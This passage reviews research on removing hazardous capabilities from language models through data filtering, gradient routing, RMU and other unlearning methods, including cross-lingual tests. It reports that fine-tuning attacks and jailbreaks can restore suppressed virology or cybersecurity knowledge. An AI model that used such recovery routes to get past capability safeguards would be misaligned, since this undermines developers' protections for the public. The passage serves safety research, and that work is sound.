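In one run, the training data contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

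To look for absorption more directly, Shilov and colleagues ran text through a trained model without masking and measured the gradients. Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, as expected under absorption, but the other weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English. The team suspects that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, which fits Blum and colleagues' results on gradients that point the same way.

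Spanish is a relatively easy target, because almost any sentence is recognizable as Spanish or English and a model can learn the same plots and characters from the English stories. Biology on Wikipedia is harder to separate, since articles about medicine also explain cells and infections. The team trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

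The table converts each model's final error into lost compute. A loss of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same error with 38% less compute. A negative value means the model did better than an ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

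The filters improved general knowledge because the team kept the amount of training constant, so more of it went to other subjects.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking has the better trade-off, because it had the higher error on biology at any given error on the neighbouring subjects. That comparison includes models partway through training, and the choice is less clear among the finished models. Compared with the weak filter, masking removed another 4 points of biology, but also another 31 points of medicine, chemistry and environment. Shilov and colleagues respond that the last few points could matter in a frontier model, which might learn a lot from the few documents that a filter misses.

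Masking withstood retraining about as well as filtering. The model trained with masking needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the ordinary model's error, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than after weak filtering (85 million). A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the forget set, needed only 13 million. Among models with equal general knowledge, masking was about as robust as weak filtering, although some of the biology came back faster at first.

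In principle, one training run could produce a model with biology for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. But with these settings, the model hardly learned biology, and had already lost 85% by the same measure before the deletion. A looser version lost 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. Wybitul and colleagues also used gradient masking to create their six models.

### GRAM

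Offering several versions of a model is the main purpose of gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Every MLP in the network gets one small extra module for each restricted subject. With input *h*, the output is

*m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*) + … + *m<sub>N</sub>E<sub>N</sub>*(*h*)

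Here *E*<sub>1</sub> is the main MLP, which is always on (*m*<sub>1</sub> = 1). The other *E<sub>i</sub>* are the modules, each with a switch *m<sub>i</sub>* that is either 0 or 1. To offer a model without virology, the developer sets the virology switch to 0.

Training alternates between two kinds of batch. On a virology batch, the virology module is on and always learns, while the rest of the network learns from only some of these batches (half in the main experiment). On a general batch, the modules are usually off, but a fifth of the time one random module is on and learns too. This trains the network to work with or without the modules.

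To compare subjects, Roland and colleagues express each result as a compute ratio. They record how an ordinary model's error on a subject falls during training and fit a curve *L* to it, which gives the error after any number of steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps for any error:

compute ratio = *L*<sup>−1</sup>(error of the tested model) / *L*<sup>−1</sup>(final error of the ordinary model)

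If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached the tested model's error after 4,000, the ratio is 0.4. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the tested model keeps and low for those it loses.

Experiments with a small model trained on children's stories show how the training rules affect entanglement. Researchers varied how often stories on the restricted topics, such as encounters with aliens, also updated the shared weights.

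| Restricted batches that update shared weights | General stories | Restricted topics, module on | Restricted topics, module off | Module off, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the shared weights learn from everything improves the model but makes the topics much harder to remove. Both rows use the same data, so entanglement depends on how the network learns from broad data as well as on the data itself. Even with full separation, the model keeps a ratio of 0.69 on the removed topics. A story about aliens has a lot in common with other stories, and the model can learn the common parts from those other stories.

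### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main experiment, the team trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code (a stand-in for specialised code). They compared GRAM with five separate models trained on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each.

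On average, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. The removed subjects were also hard to recover with fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning undid most of the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. But this fine-tuning attack used only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, while *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text to attack its filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover part of a capability, even from a filtered model.

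A simpler method did about as well. The team trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each subject. Since this method doesn't use gradient routing, much of the benefit seems to come from not training the shared weights on a subject's examples.

GRAM's virology score held steady when the team turned on all four modules at once, even though training never used that combination. By contrast, combining the adapters generally made them worse. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, a developer could offer 16 versions of one model.

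GRAM also removed subjects more thoroughly than filtering or adapters when half of the training data had no labels. In models with 400 million parameters, the average compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. The team attributes the stronger removal to absorption but hasn't tested that explanation directly. They had to make the modules much smaller for GRAM to work well in this setting.

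### Scale and cost

Roland and colleagues repeated the fully labelled comparison with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. The compute ratio for the removed subjects fell as model size increased, both with filtering and with GRAM. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with every subject, while larger ones learn more that is specific to nuclear physics or cybersecurity and can't be learned from general text.

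The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because each method was run only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was also unexpectedly high. The team had changed how it combined gradients between batches but had not reduced the extra weight it gave to the restricted subjects. It marks its guess at the correct score with a dotted line.

Training five filtered models takes five times as much compute as training one GRAM model, so GRAM saves compute only when a developer needs more than one version. A developer who wants to release a single model without virology could filter the data and train once for the same compute. GRAM makes more sense for a company that wants to give vetted virologists a model with virology capabilities that other users can't access.

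Gradient routing can also start from a trained model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) freezes models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, and routes new learning into adapters. This can isolate what the model learns after the freeze, but not the virology it learned before.

### Subject knowledge and general skills

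In these experiments, separation worked best for subjects with their own texts and vocabulary. When Roland and colleagues turned off a module, the errors in their sample sentences increased mainly on words such as "fission" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary words. This suggests that the modules hold specialised knowledge, while grammar and general reasoning stay in the shared weights.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could still write malware after its cybersecurity knowledge was removed. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, and the test measured how well the model predicted such papers. But the shared weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, so a model could do badly on the papers and still write a harmful program, especially if the prompt explained the vulnerability.

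Better labels might not solve this problem. The skills required for ordinary programming have to stay in the shared weights, so if writing malware consists mostly of those skills, there is little left to put in the module. If the module absorbed those skills as well, deleting the module would make the model worse at ordinary programming.

Cloud and colleagues argue that filtering out texts on bioweapons might leave a model able to work out the missing information from general biology, while filtering out all of biology would make it useless for biology. Routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities, but they claim only that it may improve the trade-off between entangled capabilities, not that it avoids it. Roland and colleagues add that when capabilities overlap substantially, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

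O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text, which require no precise knowledge. They cite models trained on data with less toxic and harmful content, which did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data.

The tests of GRAM also had no question set on a closely related subject, such as cell biology in the case of virology. The Wikipedia experiment did test a related subject, and the losses in that subject were much larger than those in general knowledge.

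It is also unclear whether the favourable trend continues in frontier models. Larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which should make a module more useful, but they may also be better at inferring missing knowledge from general text. Frontier models also go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

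## Removing a capability after training, and the damage it does

Filtering and gradient routing help only if a developer decides before training what to remove. To take a capability out of a finished model, the developer has to change weights that also serve other purposes. A simple argument suggests that this can't work cleanly:

1. A dangerous capability depends on components that harmless skills also use.
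2. Removing those components damages the harmless skills too.
3. Removing only the other components leaves most of the capability in place.
4. A developer therefore can't remove the capability thoroughly without damaging useful skills.

The argument's strength depends on how much the capabilities share. The third premise also assumes that what remains of the capability is still useful. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that removing knowledge of such components reduces the hazard. A model could keep 90% of a capability and still fail at the task, at least until someone supplies the missing piece.

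### WMDP and RMU

O'Brien and colleagues checked their filters with biology questions from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cover knowledge close to the most dangerous kind. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

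The same team developed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to minimise

average of ‖*h′* − *cu*‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖*h′* − *h*‖² over the retain set

Here *h* is the original model's activation at one chosen layer, and *h′* is the updated model's. *u* is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and *c* is a constant that makes the target large. The first part pushes activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless vector that later layers process poorly. The second part keeps activations for other text where they were. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

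RMU doesn't look for the components behind a capability. It only needs the network to treat the two kinds of text differently, which is difficult where their activations coincide. Suppose a token has the same activation in a virology paper and a harmless article, and the model can't separate the two cases. If both cases count equally in the averages, the best compromise is

*h′* = *h* + (*cu* − *h*)/(1 + α)

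With α = 7, the activation moves only an eighth of the way to the target. A larger α protects the harmless article better but removes less of the virology.

Chance is 25% on all three tests in the table.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
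| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

In results from 2024, the older method that removed the most biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B still left the model scoring 43.8% on biology, and it cut the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU left the conversation score at 7.10.

The biology scores are also below the 46% that a model could get by always choosing the longest answer. RMU may therefore disrupt how a model processes such questions as well as its recall of the facts.

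### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The drop in general knowledge is small overall but much larger in a few subjects. Li and colleagues published a breakdown by subject for an early version of the method, then called CUT.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 67.0% → 52.0% |
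| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |

Both models fell to about chance on the virology questions, even though these are introductory, but they kept most of their performance on college biology. This supports the second premise for the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge, but not for biology as a whole.

The cause of the damage is less certain. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so nothing in the training specifically preserved knowledge of virology. The team had collected retain sets on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them because training on them risked restoring the hazardous knowledge. That risk is a sign that the hazardous knowledge overlaps with general knowledge of these fields.

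The team also tried removing ordinary subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%, while removing physics lowered its maths score only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Physics relies heavily on maths, so the second premise would predict a larger drop in the maths score. However, that score was not far above chance before the removal, so it had little room to fall.

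### Virology and cybersecurity as test cases

The argument is weakest for virology when the aim is to remove facts. O'Brien and colleagues' success with filtering suggests that most of what the test measures depends on specific documents, which contradicts the third premise. But their filtered models could still apply such facts when a prompt supplied them, so the premise holds much better when the user already has the facts.

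Cybersecurity is harder to isolate than biology. In the first release of WMDP, more than a third of the cybersecurity questions asked models to review assembly code or individual functions, which defenders also do when looking for bugs. Li and colleagues write that most cybersecurity knowledge can serve both attack and defence, whereas some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly offensive. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general capabilities.

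### Hazardous-knowledge unlearning in 2026

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared RMU with two variants. Adaptive RMU sets *c* according to the size of the activations. Their own variant compares activations by direction instead of distance, and adjusts α during training.

One combined score multiplies what the model forgot by the general knowledge it kept, after rescaling both so that chance counts as zero knowledge. A model with 61% accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%, can score at most (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.48, even if it forgets everything hazardous.

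| Model | No unlearning | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Mistral-7B was the only model on which RMU clearly helped. The new variant had the best score on three models, but on Llama it reduced general knowledge scores to about chance. A method that works on one model can apparently severely damage another of the same size.

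Toxic language needed a different approach, because an objective like RMU's reduced it by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for a method that targets a separate direction in each of nine layers. In Llama, the toxicity directions in different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other, so suppressing one would leave much of the others. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies.

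Atil and colleagues chose small models because of a limited computing budget. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) also uses a small model, still pairing WMDP with Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the original study. Such experiments give little indication of how these methods would perform on a frontier model, which knows far more and can use reasoning to recover some of the removed knowledge.

### A controlled test of entanglement

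If entanglement causes the damage, unlearning should do less harm in a model that keeps the subjects further apart. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by changing the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. One was trained without gradient masking, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The team did not delete the weights reserved for biology, and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

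In addition to RMU, they used two methods that start from the model's error on the retain set. Weighted gradient ascent minimises

retain error − λ × weighted forget error

where tokens that the model predicts confidently get more weight. Weight divergence regularisation minimises

retain error − λ × distance of the weights from their original values

The second method never uses the forget set. It changes the weights as much as it can without harming performance on the retained subjects, so the model tends to lose any capability that isn't protected.

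The table compares the most separated models with the one trained without masking, after unlearning raised each model's error on biology by the same amount. The adjacent set contained articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the methods did not use for training.

| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
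| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Same ordering, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear ordering |

For weight divergence regularisation, the standard errors on the retain set also overlapped. RMU damaged adjacent subjects so little that the team could not tell whether the models differed.

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement makes removal more harmful, but the relationship was not smooth. With weighted gradient ascent, the models formed two groups, one with masking for at most 40% of training and one with masking for at least 60%. With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. The team trained only one model at each masking level, so differences between training runs could explain some of this.

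Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology in a few weights, which could make it easier to remove. The masked models may also have known less biology, since their main settings were copied from Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model, which had hardly learned the subject. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's errors relative to its own starting point, but raising the error by 0.4 may be easier in a model that knows less biology.

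### Does it help to know where knowledge is?

Many unlearning methods first locate the weights that store the target knowledge, then change only those. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the choice of weights affects how robust the unlearning is. A model first looks up facts about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later extracts the one it needs for the answer. Blocking only the extraction would leave the fact in the residual stream, where another prompt might reach it. The paper therefore proposes editing the MLPs that perform the lookup.

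Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is difficult to check whether a method has found the right weights. Comparing the method with another localisation method shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, for 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own 5% of the weights, chosen at random from most of the network.

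They then measured how well each unlearning method targeted the weights that stored the forget set. The score is the probability that a random weight that stored the forget set shows stronger signs of targeted change than a random weight that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It stopped the model from giving the addresses, but targeted the weights that stored them barely more than other weights. A simple gradient method that was given the right weights scored 0.915, achieved slightly better forgetting and did less damage to general performance.

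The team next fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details. The method given the right weights to target leaked the fewest email addresses afterwards, though SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driving licences.

Boglioni and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that targeting the parameters identified by localisation methods has no causal effect on how well unlearning works. The two findings are compatible because knowing the true location helps, but current methods are poor at finding it.

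In this experiment, the forget and retain sets also occupied different weights by design, so the advantage may come partly from low entanglement. In an ordinary model, the weights that store virology may also store cell biology. The team also had to use different kinds of detail in the two sets, because some methods unlearned poorly when both contained, for example, email addresses. RMU has the same difficulty separating virology from closely related subjects.

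### Avoiding shared representations

A method could also leave the shared part of a capability alone without finding the exact weights. Suppose a weight matrix receives the input *h* on a virology paper, and *g* is the direction in which unlearning pushes its output. A training step of size η changes the matrix by η*gh*<sup>T</sup>. On a harmless text with input *k*, this shifts the output by

η*g*(*h*·*k*)

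The damage is therefore proportional to the overlap between the two inputs. In the earlier example of reuse, *h* = (*s* + *u*)/√2 and *k* = (*s* + *v*)/√2 share the ingredient *s*, and their overlap is ½. If the method removes *s* from *h* before calculating the step, the overlap with *k* falls to zero. This also halves the effect on the virology paper, but doubling the step restores it.

Sondej and Yang (2025) propose an unlearning method called collapse of irrelevant representations, which they say makes unlearning robust and non-disruptive. Wybitul and colleagues count this work as indirect evidence about entanglement because it varies the unlearning algorithm and not the model.

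The calculation works only if the part unique to virology, *u*, is large enough to target. AlphaEdit, one of the methods in the *LACUNA* experiment, restricts its edits to directions that should not affect preserved knowledge. It produced the least forgetting of the methods tested. Stronger settings lowered performance on the forget and retain sets almost equally, possibly because the personal details in the two sets were too similar to leave much to target.

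### Keeping one domain and forgetting the rest

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, give up on protecting most harmless skills. They specify only what a model should keep, such as medicine, and train it to forget everything else. The model generates varied text, and training lowers the probability of that text until the model's predictions are close to uniform. At the same time, the model trains normally on medical instructions. The objective to minimise is

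λ × average log *p*(generated text) − (1 − λ) × average log *p*(medical text)

The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| Successful jailbreaks, first set | 29.2% | 0.3% |
| School maths problems | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.2% | 23.1% |

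When the predictions were close enough to uniform, the system returned a fixed refusal instead of gibberish. This tradeoff is sensible for a medical assistant but would ruin a general-purpose model.

The method also depends on shared abilities, because a medical assistant needs general language skills that the medical data can't teach by itself. When the team trained a model from random weights on that data alone, the model never learned to produce basic language.

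Exclusive unlearning does not settle the virology case either. The model could often still answer general questions whose representations were close to those of medicine, including some about health and biology. The harmful questions in the tests mostly had representations far from those of medicine. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous might be much closer, and the model could then keep the answer along with the rest of its medical knowledge.

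### When forgotten knowledge returns

Unlearned knowledge often returns after further training. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text undid their method's effect. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) cites several later evaluations in which apparent forgetting was fragile. After exclusive unlearning, fine-tuning on only 400 ordinary instructions raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 40%, and Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

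The fine-tuning data affects how to interpret such a recovery. A model fine-tuned on virology papers might have relearned the facts from those papers. Ordinary instructions can't teach it those facts, so a recovery after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

When the fine-tuning data contains the facts, researchers can use a model that never learned them as a baseline. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model treated with RMU relearned biology with about a seventh of the data that the strictly filtered model needed. Both models had learned general language and other subjects, so skills shared with those subjects can't easily explain the difference.

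Suppression also complicates the evidence about damage. RMU may do little harm to other subjects because it leaves most of the underlying components intact and only stops the model from using them on certain text. Its results therefore don't show that a developer could remove those components with equally little harm. But *LACUNA* provides some evidence that thorough removal need not be more harmful, since the method given the location of the right weights was more robust and less damaging than SimNPO.

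Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private and controls fine-tuning. Li and colleagues designed their method for this situation, and suggest that vetted virologists and security researchers could use the original model. If the company publishes the weights, it can't stop people from training the knowledge back in.

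## Whether removal in one language carries over to others

Most of the unlearning experiments so far both removed knowledge and tested the result in English. If a multilingual model stores a fact once for all its languages, unlearning with English data should remove it from all of them. If each language has its own copy of the fact, or its own way of reaching it, the fact should survive in the other languages.

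How much carries over should also depend on which layers unlearning changes. By the earlier formula, a training step on an English question affects the same question in French in proportion to the overlap between the layer's inputs for the two, with both inputs scaled to length 1. The overlap might be 0.9 in a middle layer but 0.2 in a late layer, where languages separate again. The effect on the French question would then be 90% as large as on the English one in the middle layer, but only 20% in the late layer. Even if the model stores the fact once, little will carry over if unlearning mainly changes the late layers.

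### Ordinary sentences and planted news

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, reported early evidence against the prediction. They trained BLOOM to forget a set of English sentences, and its accuracy at predicting the same sentences in other languages hardly fell. But this tests wording more than knowledge. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter version correctly predicted 36% of the tokens in the English sentences to be forgotten and 37% in other test sentences, so it had probably never memorised the sentences to be forgotten. When Choi and colleagues unlearned the sentences in ten languages, accuracy on the English versions fell to 18%, with similar drops in the other languages.

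Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, ran a better test by planting false claims in Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned nine copies of the model on the same real news articles in English, plus fake ones in a different language for each copy. In line with the prediction, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers from the copy trained on English fake articles, whatever the language of the question.

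When the fake articles were in another language, the result depended on the language of the unlearning data. The table shows the change in the number of false answers. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, were German, French, Chinese and Russian, and the low-resource languages were Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian.

| Unlearning data | Questions in English | Questions in the fake articles' language | Questions in other high-resource languages | Questions in other low-resource languages |
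|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller drops and some increases |
| The fake articles' language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| 20 other languages | +30% | Not given | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the fake articles' language | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

Before unlearning, the models often answered questions in low-resource languages at least partly in the language of the fake articles, but did so less often for high-resource languages. Lu and Koehn therefore suggest that the models answer questions in high-resource languages from knowledge that has spread between languages, and those in low-resource languages from knowledge still tied to the original text. They also argue that unlearning in 20 languages pushed the false claims into the remaining languages, but this is harder to establish because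 the number of false answers doesn't show where a model stores the claims.

### Do related languages forget together?

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) varied the language in which a model learned facts separately from the language in which it unlearned them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on *TOFU*'s fictional authors in one of five languages, then trained it to say it didn't know when asked about two of those authors.

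The models scored only 4 to 16 out of 100 in languages other than the one they had learned the facts in, so those scores had little room to fall. The drop in the original language is more informative. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language of the facts | Score before | Drop after unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
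| Chinese | 82 | 0 | 77 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 3 | 86 | 10 | 8 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 90 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 17 | 29 | 16 | 95 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers best between languages that share both a family and a script, such as English and German. Their results are stronger evidence for script than for family. The average drop was 28 points between different languages that both use the Latin alphabet, and 6 points between languages with different scripts. Unlearning in English also affected Turkish more than German, although Turkish is unrelated to English.

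The amount of training text explains only part of the pattern. Unlearning in English had the largest effect on other languages, but unlearning in Chinese, which the team also counts as well represented in the training data, had less effect than unlearning in German.

The effect of unlearning in English on Turkish is surprising because the Turkish-trained model scored only 11 on the questions in English. When the team asked the questions in English but requested answers in Turkish, the score rose by 33 points, so the model seems to have understood the questions but been unable to answer in English. Language pairs with larger gains of this kind also tended to show stronger transfer of unlearning (a correlation of 0.50).

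Unlearning left the similarity between languages mostly unchanged in the early and middle layers, and changed activations mainly in the late layers. The formula predicts weak transfer in this case, even for a fact the model stores only once. The team could also restore much of the lost performance without retraining, which suggests the facts were still in the weights.

In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues taught Aya-Expanse-8B about the same fictional authors in ten languages, so that each language had something to unlearn. Unlearning again worked mainly in the language used for it. When it did carry over to another language, the effect was often stronger in one direction. With one method, unlearning in English cut the probability of the correct answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian cut the probability in English to 20%.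 Under Blum and colleagues' formula for gradients, a small step in either language has the same effect on the other, so the difference must come from something else, such as the size of the steps or how they add up.

Farashah and colleagues tested three kinds of linguistic similarity and found that similar sentence structure best predicted transfer, but the correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 account for only 12–16% of the variance. Unlike Lu and Koehn, they found that transfer did not run mainly through high-resource languages.

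*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. Another language reached the same level of removal as the language used for unlearning in fewer than 20% of cases. This is a strict standard, since a model could lose most of the knowledge in a language and still fall short. The hardest languages to reach were mostly low-resource, but they also included Russian and Chinese, so a large share of the training data does not guarantee that removal will carry over to a language.

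### When a low score is not forgetting

A model can also score badly in another language for reasons unrelated to forgetting. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on personal details about fictional people in five languages, then unlearned the details of some of those people in English only. Afterward the model answered almost everything in Chinese, while the scoring method compared its answers with references in the language of the question. The share of exactly correct answers therefore fell to zero in English, German, Korean and Russian, which could be mistaken for perfect transfer, and it also fell to about zero for the people whose details were meant to be kept. Some of the Chinese answers suggested that the model had retained the details it was meant to forget.

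*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that strong forgetting often reflected broad damage rather than precise removal. After unlearning facts in Arabic with one method, the model scored 0.596 in Arabic on the facts it should have kept, but averaged 0.030 on them in other languages. This would have looked like successful transfer in a test that covered only the forget set, so the retain set has to cover each language too.

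### Removing the shared part of a fact

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested the prediction about shared storage more directly. They used *TOFU*'s fictional authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and wrote Hindi and Chinese in both their own scripts and the Latin alphabet. A model passes their test if its outputs show no statistically significant difference from those of a model that never learned the facts.

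Most unlearning methods failed in other languages, but in the multilingual models they had also failed in English, so this is weak evidence about transfer. The exception was the researchers' own method, UNLEARN, which estimates which directions in the weights store the facts, separates them from directions that other tasks use, and removes them. After UNLEARN was applied in English, Llama 3 passed the unlearning test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. How closely languages are related can't explain the difference between the two Hindi results, because both are the same language.

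They then compared the directions UNLEARN found for each language and split them into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each. Removing the common part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's remainder made it forget them mainly in that language.

This is the best evidence that a shared part of the weights supports a fact in several languages, though it comes from the researchers' own method and from facts added by fine-tuning. It also shows why passing a removal test in one language is weak evidence that the fact is gone. A model can pass in English after losing only the English-specific part and keeping the shared part.

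Unlearning in all languages but one also worked better on the remaining language than unlearning in a single language did. Lu and Koehn's result with 20 languages seems to contradict this, but their 20 included neither English nor the language of the fake articles, so the choice of languages may matter more than the number.

### English training that reduces toxicity elsewhere

The clearest example of successful transfer is in reducing toxic language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train six models on 24,576 English examples, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. DPO raises the probability of the harmless continuation relative to the toxic one.

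They then tested the models on prompts in 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In the other five models, it fell by 59–86%. The reduction in mGPT was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

Li and colleagues trace the transfer to neurons in the MLPs. The same neurons respond to toxic prompts in many languages, and the vectors they add to the residual stream promote toxic words in several languages. Training in English makes these neurons less active, which affects the other languages too. Transfer was stronger for languages whose sentences the model matched more reliably with their English translations.

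The training also made the text less fluent by the team's measure and, in the larger models, less varied. But BLOOM's scores on general tests in four languages hardly changed, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to explain the result.

Later work with another training method gave mixed results. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 300 harmless sentences in one language, without toxic examples to avoid. In Aya-Expanse-8B, training in Spanish lowered the average toxicity score across seven languages from 23.1% to 12.6%, but training in English raised it by 2 points. Toxicity also rose slightly in English, so there was no reduction to carry over to other languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that such transfer is unreliable, particularly for low-resource languages and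 those with complex word forms.

### Why facts and behaviours may transfer differently

The training method alone can't explain why toxicity transferred better than facts, because Xiang and colleagues also used DPO. More plausibly, toxicity transferred better because it is one tendency that appears in many contexts. If a common set of neurons drives it, making them less active reduces toxicity in every language. A fact about one author has to be retrieved and then put into words, and unlearning can block the second step in one language without affecting retrieval or the wording in other languages.

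Reducing toxicity is also easier than unlearning a fact. Any harmless continuation counts as success, while unlearning a fact requires suppressing one particular answer however the question is worded.

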